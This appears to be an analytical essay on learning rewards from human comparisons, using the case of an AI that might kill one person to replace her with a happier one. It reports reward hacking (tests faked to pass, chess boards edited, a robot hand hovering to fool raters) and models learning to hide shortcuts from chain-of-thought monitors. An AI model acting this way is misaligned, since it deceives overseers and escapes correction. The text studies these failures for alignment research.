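Neither a million more comparisons nor a bigger network would reduce the gap. An AI trained on this reward has no reason to prefer either route, although nine in ten raters prefer the same one.

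The result can be worse if Bea is a little happier, with a welfare of 11, and 90 percent of raters still prefer route A. The model can now fit their choices, but only by learning that a year at 11 is worth about 1.1 less than a year at 10. An AI trained on that reward would leave Ann at 10 rather than raise her welfare to 11. Suppose the designers add an equal number of comparisons in which Ann's welfare rises from 10 to 11, and 90 percent of raters prefer the rise. The training data then contain the same welfare figures with opposite answers, so the model fits them best by treating 10 and 11 as equally good and predicting 50 percent for both pairs.

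Adding names is only a partial fix. The model can match the raters by making each of Ann's years worth 1.1 more than each of Bea's. But suppose raters also see Bea living there first and the AI replacing her with Ann, and 90 percent of them prefer that Bea survive. To match both sets of answers, the model would have to make each woman's years worth more than the other's, which is impossible, so it predicts 50 percent again. The raters object to replacing whoever is already there and have no preference between Ann and Bea themselves.

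If the features show that an action is a killing, the model can fit all these comparisons. The raters' choices about Ann's own welfare imply that an extra point of welfare for one year is worth about 1.1 in the model's units. To match their preference for route A over a Bea at 11, the model needs a one-off penalty for the killing of about 4.4, or four points of welfare. Over two years, a Bea at 13 gains six points on Ann, which is more than the penalty, so the AI would kill Ann for her. Perhaps no rater would approve, but the designers asked only about a Bea at 10 or 11, and the model simply adds gains and penalties together.

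Some methods score features of the whole clip. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) defines the reward as $R(\xi) = w^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ contains the features of trajectory $\xi$ and $w$ their weights. The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their features. If the features include total welfare but nothing about killings, the model must again predict a 50 percent chance of preferring either clip when their totals are equal. Adding the feature "welfare of people who owe their place to a killing" lets the model learn the no-credit rule by giving that feature a weight that cancels the ordinary credit.

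Raters also have to see the relevant cases. If nobody dies in any of the clips, for example, no number of comparisons can reveal what raters think of killing. An environment limits which trajectories are possible and which features raters can observe, so *CRED* (2026), a later version of that work, varies the environment as well as the clips.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) contrasts the standard "partial-return" model with one based on *regret*, in which raters judge how far each clip falls short of what the agent could have achieved. The regret model is wrong about Ann in the same way if the underlying reward counts only welfare, because when Bea is as happy as Ann, both routes achieve the best possible total and neither involves any regret.

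### Reward models with a memory

A reward model can drop the assumption that steps are independent. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state $h$ that the model updates at every step:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

This has the same form as the memory for Ann's world, except that the model has to learn what to store. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers forward from step to step. Early and colleagues train it on scores for whole trajectories rather than on comparisons.

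One of their five tasks resembles the no-credit rule. An agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone, but the state shows only its current position. A model without memory predicted the trajectories' scores with a mean squared error of 7.764. The best all-round model with memory had an error of 0.391, and its hidden state clearly separated having the key from not having it. Agents given the true reward but no memory performed poorly, so learning the right objective would not be enough if the AI itself couldn't remember.

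Early and colleagues used artificial scores from a known rule, not human judgements. They swapped some labels at random to imitate unreliable raters. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before the model with memory did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, turned to real comparisons, which they made themselves. Their model gives each step a reward that can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and multiplies it by a weight that can depend on the whole clip:

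$$S = \sum_t w_t(\text{whole clip})\;\hat r_t(\text{clip up to step } t).$$

If every weight is 1 and each reward ignores the past, this reduces to the standard model. Kim and colleagues used the learned rewards to train simulated robots. The table shows average scores, with the benchmark's hand-written reward for reference.

| Tasks | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
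|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or a fall. With 300 comparisons, a one-legged robot trained using the model also learned to do double backflips, which an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn. The reward for a double backflip has to depend on how many times the robot has already flipped.

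The table doesn't show that memory alone explains the Preference Transformer's results. The LSTM reward also has a memory, but it did little better than the Markov reward in the maze and worse with the robot arm. The Preference Transformer also did well when artificial raters simply added up step rewards, perhaps because its rewards are easier to learn from.

Two details would matter for Ann. During training, the robots receive the step rewards $\hat r_t$ but not the weights. If the model represented the raters' disapproval as a low weight on Bea's years, that disapproval would not affect the robots' training. The reward at each step also depends only on events within the length of a clip. If raters watched ten-year clips, a killing eleven years ago would no longer affect the reward.

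Memory also doesn't help if the inputs leave out the event. In the key task, the agent's past positions show whether it visited the key, but a list of yearly welfare figures doesn't show that the AI killed Ann. If both routes consist of four years at 10, an LSTM or a transformer receives the same sequence for both and has to predict 50 percent, just as the memoryless model did.

The later *RLAF* (2025) also learns a history-dependent objective, but a small automaton generates the comparisons instead of people. A designer who could write the three-setting memory for Ann's world could use it to produce as many comparisons as training required. *RLAF* proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy for the true history-dependent objective if the comparisons are consistent, the agent explores enough and the reward model can represent the preferences. A reward model that takes only welfare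 as input does not meet the last condition.

*PrefMoE* (2026) also treats human preferences as often non-Markovian, but it criticizes existing models for fitting one reward to everybody. It models several kinds of rater separately. If the 10 percent who prefer Bea's route are a group with a consistent view, such a model can represent that view instead of treating it as noise. The designers still have to decide whose preferences the AI should follow.

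*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes back to adding up step rewards, but also trains the model to predict the reasons raters give for their choices. Failure to predict these reasons could warn that the model's inputs are missing something raters care about. For example, if raters often answer "because the AI killed someone" and the model can't predict when they will, its inputs probably don't include information about whether the AI killed anyone.

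### Reward models for language-model agents

A language-model agent produces a trajectory of messages, tool calls and results. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains such an agent with a single reward $R(\tau)$, given at the end of the trajectory $\tau$. The agent also receives the history so far as input. In principle, this setup allows $R$ to be any function of the trajectory, including the no-credit rule.

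In practice the function may depend only on the end of the trajectory. According to *Search-P1* (2026), the standard reward for agents that search for information is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. This is an end-state objective, although the training algorithm applies it to a whole trajectory. *Search-P1* also rewards the steps the agent takes, partly by having it write a plan first and comparing its steps with that plan.

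Input limits can also remove part of the history. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) uses what it calls a trajectory reward model, an eight-billion-parameter language model that outputs a single score. Its input is limited to 768 tokens (pieces of words) during training and 1,024 when it scores the agent. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge of an agent's success receives only about the first 500 characters of each tool result, so a harmful action recorded on line 40 of a log could leave the score unchanged. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on agents that operate a computer, represents each observation as a single screenshot, so the models cannot detect changes that never appear on the screen.

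*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick the better of two trajectories for the same task when they see all the tool calls and results. The trajectories have between 2 and 64 turns. Many of the worse ones look convincing, for example because the agent confidently reports a result that its tools never returned. A judge can detect this only by comparing the final message with what happened earlier. A panel of language models chose the preferred trajectories. Two people who independently judged 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other, scoring between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

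When an agent should refuse a request, Wang and colleagues judge it by its worst unsafe episode. An agent that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses still fails. With a running total, enough good steps could make up for a bad one. If four steps have safety scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1, the total is 2, but a rule based on the worst step gives −1. In Ann's world, such a rule would prevent Bea's happy years from compensating for the killing. Like other rules based on a minimum, though, it would give the AI no reason to avoid a second killing that was no worse than the first.

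Current judges have trouble applying such standards to long records. Wang and colleagues tested purpose-built reward models and general language models, and all types became much less accurate as trajectories got longer. Short video-like records can also be hard to judge. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), four general-purpose models picked which of two robot trajectories had made more progress, and were right 61 to 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But an AI that looks after people for decades would produce a far longer record than any in these tests, and a judge would have to find one killing in it and take it into account when scoring everything that came afterwards.

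## What human raters notice, and what scoring the path does to trained models

People also have trouble judging long records. Four years in Ann's world contain about 2.1 million minutes, and a lethal injection might take one of them. Raters who watched 100,000 random one-minute clips would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. Designers therefore have to choose which moments to show or ask raters to judge all four years. But people don't weigh all of a sequence when they judge it as a whole.

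### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues had 32 volunteers put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and added 30 more, during which the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt but usually a little less. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it involved more pain overall.

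Kahneman's explanation is the *peak-end rule*. People remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and pay little attention to how long it lasted:

$$\text{remembered intensity} \approx \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}.$$

If the pain is 8 for the first minute and falls to 6 by the end of the long trial, people remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 7.

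A reward model trained on these choices would draw a bad conclusion. Under the standard comparison model, which adds up a score for each moment, the shared 60 seconds cancel out. The extra 30 seconds must then account for the whole preference, so their total score is

$$\ln\frac{22}{10} \approx 0.79.$$

This is positive, so an AI trained on it would keep people's hands in the water. Comparing 30 seconds of cold water with no water would presumably correct the mistake, but the designers would first have to suspect the mistake.

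The peak-end rule is path-dependent, but it does not protect Ann. Applied to whole routes, it gives A a score of 10 and both B and C a score of 11. This stretches the rule, which describes how people remember their own experiences. Applied to Ann's life alone, it gives 10 whether she lives for two years or four, so killing her does not lower the score.

People judge other people's lives in a similar way. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Diener, Wirtz and Oishi asked participants to rate the life of a fictional character who died suddenly. Doubling the length of a happy life made little difference to the ratings, and adding five pleasant but less happy years to a very happy life lowered them. If designers ask raters only how good each life was, an AI trained on their ratings could learn to end lives at their best, even though rating a short life highly doesn't mean approving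 of a murder that shortened it.

### Intuitions about creating and killing

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants for *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They cared about both total and average welfare, and thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. They even accepted a counterintuitive result of averaging, preferring to add suffering people to a world where people were suffering even more if this raised the average. However, their preference for the better total grew stronger when the experimenters prompted them to reflect.

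Raters with these intuitions would count Bea's happiness in favor of route B and would also prefer B's higher average in the final year. Their judgements would protect Ann only if they objected to killing.

In ten earlier studies by Caviola and other colleagues, *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (2021), 4,662 participants found it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans. The difference persisted even when the animals had greater mental capacities than some of the humans. An AI that learned from these raters would therefore judge such harm partly by the victim's species, which Singer rejects. It is hard to guess how such raters would treat artificial minds.

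Participants in the 2022 experiments judged which populations are better, and those in the 2021 dilemmas weighed killing some individuals against saving others who already exist. To judge replacement, raters would have to weigh a killing against the happiness of someone new. Neither set of studies tested that, and designers can't work out how raters would judge it by combining the two results.

Raters' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. A rater may think of murder after seeing a syringe, but of happiness after seeing only two happy women. Tan and colleagues also criticize treating a judgement about one norm as an all-things-considered preference. "Did the AI kill anyone?" is a different question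 from "Which clip do you prefer?", and an answer to the first can support a constraint that no amount of welfare outweighs.

### What raters would have to see

Raters can object to a replacement only if they know it happened. Each row of the table adds to what the rows above it show.

| Raters see | What they can now distinguish |
|---|---|
| The final year | Someone at 10 from someone at 11 |
| Every year, with names | A world where Ann lives on from one where she disappears |
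| How Ann died | Killing from illness |
| What else the AI could have done | An incurable illness from one the AI chose not to treat |
| What the AI did before the clip began | An accident from a trap the AI set years earlier |

Raters need at least the third row to treat B and C differently. But the AI influences what they see. OpenAI, which took part in the 2017 work on backflips, reported that a simulated robot hand in that project was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters judged the picture correctly, but the camera angle hid the fact that the hand wasn't holding anything.

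### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Developers can reward a model for its results, for its steps, or for both. A *result reward* comes once, at the end, when a program passes its tests or an answer matches the correct one. A *step reward* scores what the model does along the way. Results are usually easier to check, and a developer who rewards only results doesn't need to know the best method in advance. But every method that gets the result earns the same score, including methods the developer would have forbidden.

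*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a model they trained to write code. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it found ways to make the tests count as passed without solving the problem. One way was to end the program early with the signal that normally means success. The reward was based on the final state, which looked the same as it would have after honest work.

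Models also take shortcuts when somebody only tells them to get a result. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 percent of 123 runs. The experiment illustrates how many methods an instruction to win leaves open, but because Palisade tested finished models, it doesn't show which part of their training led them to cheat.

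An obvious remedy is to inspect the steps and penalize shortcuts. Current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and often write there that they are about to cheat. In *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor of this reasoning to the reward made the model more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light. With too much pressure, the model kept taking shortcuts but hid its intentions.

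To see why, suppose passing the tests earns 1 point. Honest work passes 30 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 95 percent of the time. A monitor deducts 1 point whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects 90 percent of the shortcuts that the model discusses in its reasoning and 10 percent of those it doesn't.

| Behavior | Points for tests | Average deduction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
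| Honest work | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut, discussed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The deduction makes honest work score higher than a shortcut that the model mentions. But a model that already takes shortcuts gains 0.80 if it stops mentioning them, and only 0.25 if it stops taking them.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which something like this happened, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents its safety work on that model. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google meant to penalize shortcuts in the model's solutions, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

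Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the training was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

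These figures measure different things, so we can combine them only roughly. If shortcuts increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary would therefore have come from the model writing less about each shortcut rather than mentioning fewer of them.

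Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. But the comparison is one small run, and Google can count an unmentioned shortcut only if it is evident from the solution.

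OpenAI had a similar accident with less visible damage. Using a new automated check, it found that some training runs had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in OpenAI's ability to monitor these models, though the company can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still avoids grading reasoning, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to omit thoughts that reveal misbehavior.

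*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that reasoning can become misleading even when the grader sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start producing safe-looking reasoning as well. If such reasoning tends to precede safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces the reasoning.

This doesn't mean that scoring the path always backfires. A score can only be based on the record of a path, and training against that record can change how accurate it is. For Ann, the record is the log of killings. The more killings it misses, the less welfare Bea needs before the no-credit rule favors replacing Ann. If we use Google's figures purely for illustration, a rise in the share of killings missed from 11.2 to 36.4 percent would lower that threshold from about 179 points to 55, without any change to the rule.

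### Mistaking means for ends

Rewarding steps can go wrong even if the record of them is perfect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables, or she might dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference will either serve her food she dislikes or fail to look for healthier ice cream.

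A rater who compares two short clips creates the same ambiguity. If one clip ends with a robot at the foot of a ladder and the other ends with it at the top, near a key, she will prefer the second because of what she expects to happen next. Marklund and colleagues model her judgement as the reward in the clip plus the value she anticipates after it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T).$$

The standard method assumes that the rater judged only the reward within the clip, so it assigns reward to the top of the ladder itself. If each clip shows a single move from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward for a state is its anticipated value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes actual reward and anticipated value.

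Even a small mixture can be disastrous. In the main example, an agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through a means worth −1, reaches a goal worth $M$, and then returns to the ordinary state. Each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds with probability $\epsilon$, and the agent can stay at the means indefinitely. If it moves on immediately, with $M$ = 100 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average, about 100 of them in the ordinary state.

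| Policy | True average per step | Average if the means scores +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going for the goal | (−1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97 | (1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.99 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

The learner's only mistake is scoring the means 1 instead of −1, a tiny error compared with 100. Yet the agent now stays at the means forever and earns the worst possible true average. Marklund and colleagues say this happens because the agent can't reach the goal often and can stay at the means, which is much worse than average but looks promising.

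Something close to this happened in 2018, when researchers trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist their compulsions, at first for a minute and later for longer. If the AI learns to value the short exercises and gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, it may keep assigning short exercises and never cure anyone. Their proof covers only the example with three states, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of the mistake.

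The penalty for killing is ambiguous in the same way. If raters dislike a clip that ends with Ann's death, they may be objecting to the killing itself or to the two years they expect her to lose. Suppose every victim in the training clips had 20 points of welfare left. A penalty of 20 per killing and a penalty equal to the welfare lost would then fit the comparisons equally well. For McMahan's man with one day to live, the first penalty is still 20 and the second is almost nothing. Designers could test which penalty fits better by showing raters killings of people with different amounts of life left.

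Longer clips would also help, since raters wouldn't have to guess what comes next. But the peak-end rule matters more as clips get longer, and raters may ignore how many years somebody lost. Showing them the totals as well as the clips might help with both problems, as long as the totals include how each person died.

There is also a known way to reward progress without making an agent cling to it, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, and rewards only changes in that number. Without discounting, these bonuses add up to

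$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

An agent that stays on the ladder gains nothing, and one that climbs down and up again loses as much as it gains. But the total depends only on the first and last states, so this method can't penalize a killing along the way. That penalty has to be part of the true reward, and somebody has to decide that killing matters in itself, not just as a sign of bad things to come.

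### What language models prefer

Researchers can also infer what a model values from its own choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and fitted a score to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, and the scores predicted their choices better. Some of the scores were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

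Such results are evidence that a model's choices between outcomes have some structure. We learn much less from them about paths, because each description gets one score, and most descriptions leave out how the outcome came about. A model that ranks "one person at 11" above "one person at 10" could object to killing Ann or be indifferent to how she died, and its ranking of the two populations would be the same.

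One of Mazeika's tests does involve sequences, using 20 small scenarios in which one state, such as working hard, may lead to another, such as a promotion. In larger models, the first state's score was closer to the score expected from the states it could lead to, so these models seem to value some things as means. But an AI could value states this way while caring only about where they lead, and it could then value killing Ann as a means to Bea.

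Giving each outcome a fixed score also hides option-dependence. The populations in Meacham's example were ten people at 10, the same ten plus ten more at 5, and all twenty at 9. A model that shared the usual judgements might choose the first over the third 90 percent of the time, the third over the second 90 percent of the time, and be evenly split between the first and the second. Under the standard comparison model, with one score per outcome, the first two results imply that it would choose the first over the second about 99 percent of the time. Fitting the scores would count the gap between that figure and the even split as error.

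Another reason for caution is that the cultural values models appear to hold can change with the format of the questions, as *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) later found. A forced choice is a particular problem in Ann's case because, if a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, which looks like indifference between letting her live and killing her.

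A test of path preferences would hold the final state fixed and change the route. Testers could ask whether it is worse for Bea to be there because the AI killed Ann or because Ann died of an illness. They could then raise Bea's welfare from 11 to 50 and to 1,000. A model that changes its answer at some point is weighing the killing against Bea's welfare, while one that never does may be treating the killing as forbidden. Testers would also need to put the model in charge of a simulated Ann, reward it for total welfare, and give it a log it could edit, because a model that only chooses between two sentences has nothing to gain by hiding a killing.
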